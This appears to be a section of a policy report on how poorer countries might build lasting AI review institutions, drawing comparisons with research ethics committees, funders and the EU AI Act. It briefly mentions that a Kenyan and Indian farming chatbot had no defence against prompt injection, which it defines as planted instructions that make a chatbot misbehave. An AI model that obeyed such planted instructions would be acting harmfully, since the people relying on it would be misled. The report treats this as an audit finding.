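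A country's own laws decide which of the following powers its officials actually hold.

| Point of control | Who can use it | What they can refuse or require | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Ministries and tender boards | Refuse to buy without local tests, incident reports and agreed liability | Systems that companies and citizens choose for themselves |
| Licensing | Sector regulators | Withhold permission to sell a service | Open models that anyone can download |
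| Banks | Central bank | Make a bank answer for software that rejects loans | Unlicensed lenders that work through an app from abroad |
| Hospitals | Medical regulators; ethics committees for research | Keep out diagnostic software that fails on local patients | A doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone |
| Elections | Electoral commission | Set rules for registered parties and broadcasters | Anonymous accounts and foreign campaigns |
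| Personal data | Data protection authority and courts | Stop collection, order deletion, demand an impact assessment | Copies abroad and models that companies have already trained |
| Internet access | Communications ministry | Block a service until the company changes it | People who use VPNs |

None of these powers lets a government inspect a new model before its developer releases it elsewhere, or stop the developer from building it. They also work better for countries with large markets. Meta had good reason to satisfy Brazil, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a country with a small share of a company's sales may get no answer to its demands.

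Licensing is the least developed of these powers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a 2023 Kenyan bill that would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and required licences. Critics thought it too narrow and hard to enforce. A Nigerian bill would require risk assessments but does not sort systems by how dangerous they are, so a regulator would have little guidance on where to start.

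Research ethics committees do not always control what happens in their own countries either. Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee had the power to refuse a hepatitis B vaccine trial, but a health minister and a foreign dean stopped it. The Bandim Health Project, a Danish research group, planned the trial with 14,000 newborns and $1.6 million from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only half the babies would receive the vaccine shortly after birth, although doctors already know that early vaccination is very good at preventing infection from the mother. The protocol records that the committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025, according to *‘Suspended or Cancelled’: Guinea-Bissau Health Minister Halts Controversial Hepatitis B Trial* (Cullinan, 2026). In January the minister, who had taken office after a coup, announced the halt and said that the committee lacked the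 technical resources to approve the study. The Danish university also paused it. CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau* reports that the dean cited possible conflicts of interest in the local approval and asked the World Health Organization's ethics committee for a review.

Because frontier models are developed abroad, an office set up to approve them has nothing to approve, and a treasury will find it easy to cut. A data protection authority or a procurement board is more likely to last because it has decisions to make whether or not a sponsor is interested.

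### Who could make local review compulsory

Many ethics committees had work because American rules made their approval a condition of federal research money. No funder or foreign regulator yet requires AI projects to get a local reviewer's approval in the same way.

The EU's AI Act looks like the nearest equivalent because it applies outside Europe. It covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there (William Fry, *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act*). For example, a South African company that sells recruitment software to European employers must comply (Afriwise, *Extraterritorial Application of the EU AI Act*). The rule about output covers AI systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on, according to Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With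 It*.

But the Act mainly protects people in Europe. If the same South African company sold its software only to employers in Durban, those clauses would normally not apply. Even when they apply, the company answers to European authorities, so a South African regulator gets no cases or fees. The American ethics rule, by contrast, gives local committees work. The European requirements for high-risk systems have also been delayed until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

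The Act could still have an indirect influence if other governments copy it, as many copied Europe's data protection law. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* concludes that the idea may overestimate the Act's impact, though it was too early to measure that impact. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. Even if governments did copy the Act, they would risk compliance only on paper, because they would not have Europe's regulators to enforce it.

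Lenders have more direct influence on poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year specifically on AI for development, and that about a dozen institutions provide most of it. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for its projects do not mention AI. Some funders have paid for evaluations voluntarily, but they can choose not to evaluate the next system. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published an audit of hospital software in Brazil, and it turned an ethics check for pandemic projects into a permanent internal tool.

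A binding condition would not cost much. One per cent of that spending would be $3.5 million to $6 million a year, while Fogarty's research-ethics training averaged a little over $3 million a year worldwide in its first twelve years. The Equator Principles of 2003 are a precedent. Under them, banks began to require environmental and social assessments from borrowers, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with creating new professions in poorer countries. For the same to happen with AI, the people who assess a project would have to be local, because a lender in a hurry could otherwise hire a firm from London.

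Companies' own requirements are weaker still. AI developers' usage policies forbid some uses, but the developers enforce these policies themselves and do not generally ask for a local body's approval. They could ask for more when they give their products away. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's models to health and education programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that these programmes will depend on one company for both the model and the benchmarks, and they want the partnership to include independent evaluation.

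Outside demand for AI review may not have had time to develop. Researchers ran clinical trials for decades before medical journal editors made public registration a condition of publication in 2005, and registrations on the main American site then tripled within two years. A dozen AI funders could create demand as quickly. Until some do, the lack of outside demand is the difference that most reduces the chance that AI review bodies will last, because such demand kept many ethics committees busy.

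### Which skills last

A committee member who studied the Belmont Report in 2003 can still use it, but AI rules and techniques go out of date much sooner. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after the Act came into force, changing deadlines and adding prohibited practices. An official who learned the original timetable in 2025 would have been giving wrong advice by August 2026.

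Some auditing skills last longer, such as comparing error rates between groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, used the same software toolkit to do this in its 2019–2020 audit of a child-welfare model and its 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that warns staff when a patient may be getting worse. The auditors compared Robot Laura's predictions with patients' actual outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68 of every 100 alerts for men were correct, compared with 39 for women. The system was deliberately set to overpredict deaths so that it would miss fewer, and it predicted roughly twice as many as occurred. An auditor could do the same calculations for a system that a hospital has just bought.

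Assessing newer AI systems also takes newer knowledge. Eticas later assessed a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Its developers had carefully tested it on prepared questions, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that make a chatbot misbehave. Few auditors trained in 2019 would have known to look for that. The guide to such assessments that Eticas wrote with Germany's development agency came out in 2024 and needed a new edition in 2026.

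The skills that last are mostly those closest to a ministry's ordinary work. An official who can ask what a system really predicts, collect a fair sample of local cases, compare errors between groups and write the results into a contract will still be useful in ten years. Knowledge of attack methods, benchmark names and the limits of particular products needs updating every year or so.

Research ethics has also changed, but committees had years to adjust. The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration of Helsinki many times since 1964, most recently in 2024, and genetic research made committees that were used to drug trials rethink consent. AI changes faster, so a review body's staff need regular retraining, which raises its running costs. A body that depends on a single grant is therefore less likely to last, and a one-off course is a poorer investment. An office with a steady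 flow of cases has an advantage because its staff learn from them.

### Rival sponsors

A few Western funders dominated research-ethics training, but governments now compete to offer AI help and rules. Jahangir and Hendrix record several offers that governments made at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye called for a UN convention, Japan promoted the principles it had launched with other governments, South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub, and India promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the Global South.

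The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, do not agree that there should be global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that when the UN launched its dialogue on AI governance, the American official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China warned against a club of wealthy nations. The Centre for Asian Affairs' *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) argues that China prefers vague principles and non-binding rules, and steers discussion away from surveillance and data governance.

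Competition might let recipients hold out for better terms. The clearest recent test is the health agreements that the United States has been negotiating with individual African governments. Zimbabwe rejected one worth $367 million because it required immediate access to data on dangerous microbes with no guaranteed share of the benefits (Africanews, *Zambia rejects US health aid over mining partnership ties*, 2026). Zambia asked for revisions. Kenya signed first, but petitioners argued that its agreement gave foreigners too much access to health data and broke the country's data protection law (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

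These countries lost, or risked losing, substantial health funding. An American programme covered 32% to 42% of Zimbabwe's HIV spending between 2018 and 2020, while the government covered 2% to 12% (Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*). In Kenya, the High Court suspended the agreement in December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in October 2026 because patients depended on treatment the agreement paid for (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). On 8 December the High Court annulled the $1.6 billion agreement, ruling that the process behind it had violated the constitution (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026).

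Domestic law and politics seem to explain these refusals better than rival offers do. Kenya's petitioners could cite a data protection act and a constitution, and petitioners in a country without them would have had a weaker case however many sponsors were competing. AI training should be easier to refuse than HIV drugs, because turning down a course does not put lives at risk. Refusing will get harder once hospitals and tax offices run on a sponsor's systems.

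Rivalry between AI sponsors improves the terms for recipients, but it also makes outside demand for review harder to establish, a problem not seen in the health cases. A university that wanted NIH money had to have its studies reviewed, because no other funder offered nearly as much. If one AI sponsor requires independent review and another does not, a government that dislikes scrutiny can choose the second.

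The more familiar worry is that AI standards are incompatible. The EU sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, sorts risks by kind, including environmental damage and harm to African values. Someone trained in one scheme would need time to learn the other. Ethics committees have dealt with a milder version of this problem. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration of Helsinki and instead required them to follow good clinical practice, which has much less guidance on placebos. Committees could work with both standards because each required independent review and consent. AI sponsors have not yet agreed on such a shared minimum. On balance, rivalry between sponsors probably helps countries that already have laws and a few experts who can choose between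 offers, and makes lasting institutions less likely in countries that have neither.

### Governments that want AI for themselves

Governments seldom wanted ethics committees for their own sake, but they do want AI. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly that AI could transform health care, farming and government. India has approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme, and Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion by 2028. A government that spends this much has a reason to find out whether the systems work, so a review office could gain domestic support that foreign grants cannot provide.

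So far little of the money has gone to oversight. Brazil's plan sets aside less than 0.5 per cent for it, or at most about $21 million, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That could still be more than Fogarty spent on ethics training in sub-Saharan Africa in twelve years, so a small share of a national AI budget can matter. But the ratio suggests that a government's desire for AI doesn't imply a desire for oversight. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents, along with tax incentives.

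Domestic demand for oversight often comes from outside the government. A consumer federation and a senator brought the Kenyan challenges to the health agreement. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups sued the city over a facial recognition system that it could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. The city government wanted AI enough to break its own rules, and a review office under the same officials might have had trouble stopping it.

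The Grok cases are more encouraging because ministries acted without a funder asking them to. The harm was easy to see and fell on women and children, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread in such cases. But a government could use the same blocking powers to silence a chatbot that criticised it, so courts need the power to overrule ministries that can act quickly.

Domestic ambition helped research ethics too, but the University of Botswana's ambition for research led to ethics review only because the university also required approval for its own staff's studies. Governments' ambitions for AI are larger and better funded, which makes lasting institutions more likely, but only where a law, a court or a finance ministry makes AI spending conditional on review.
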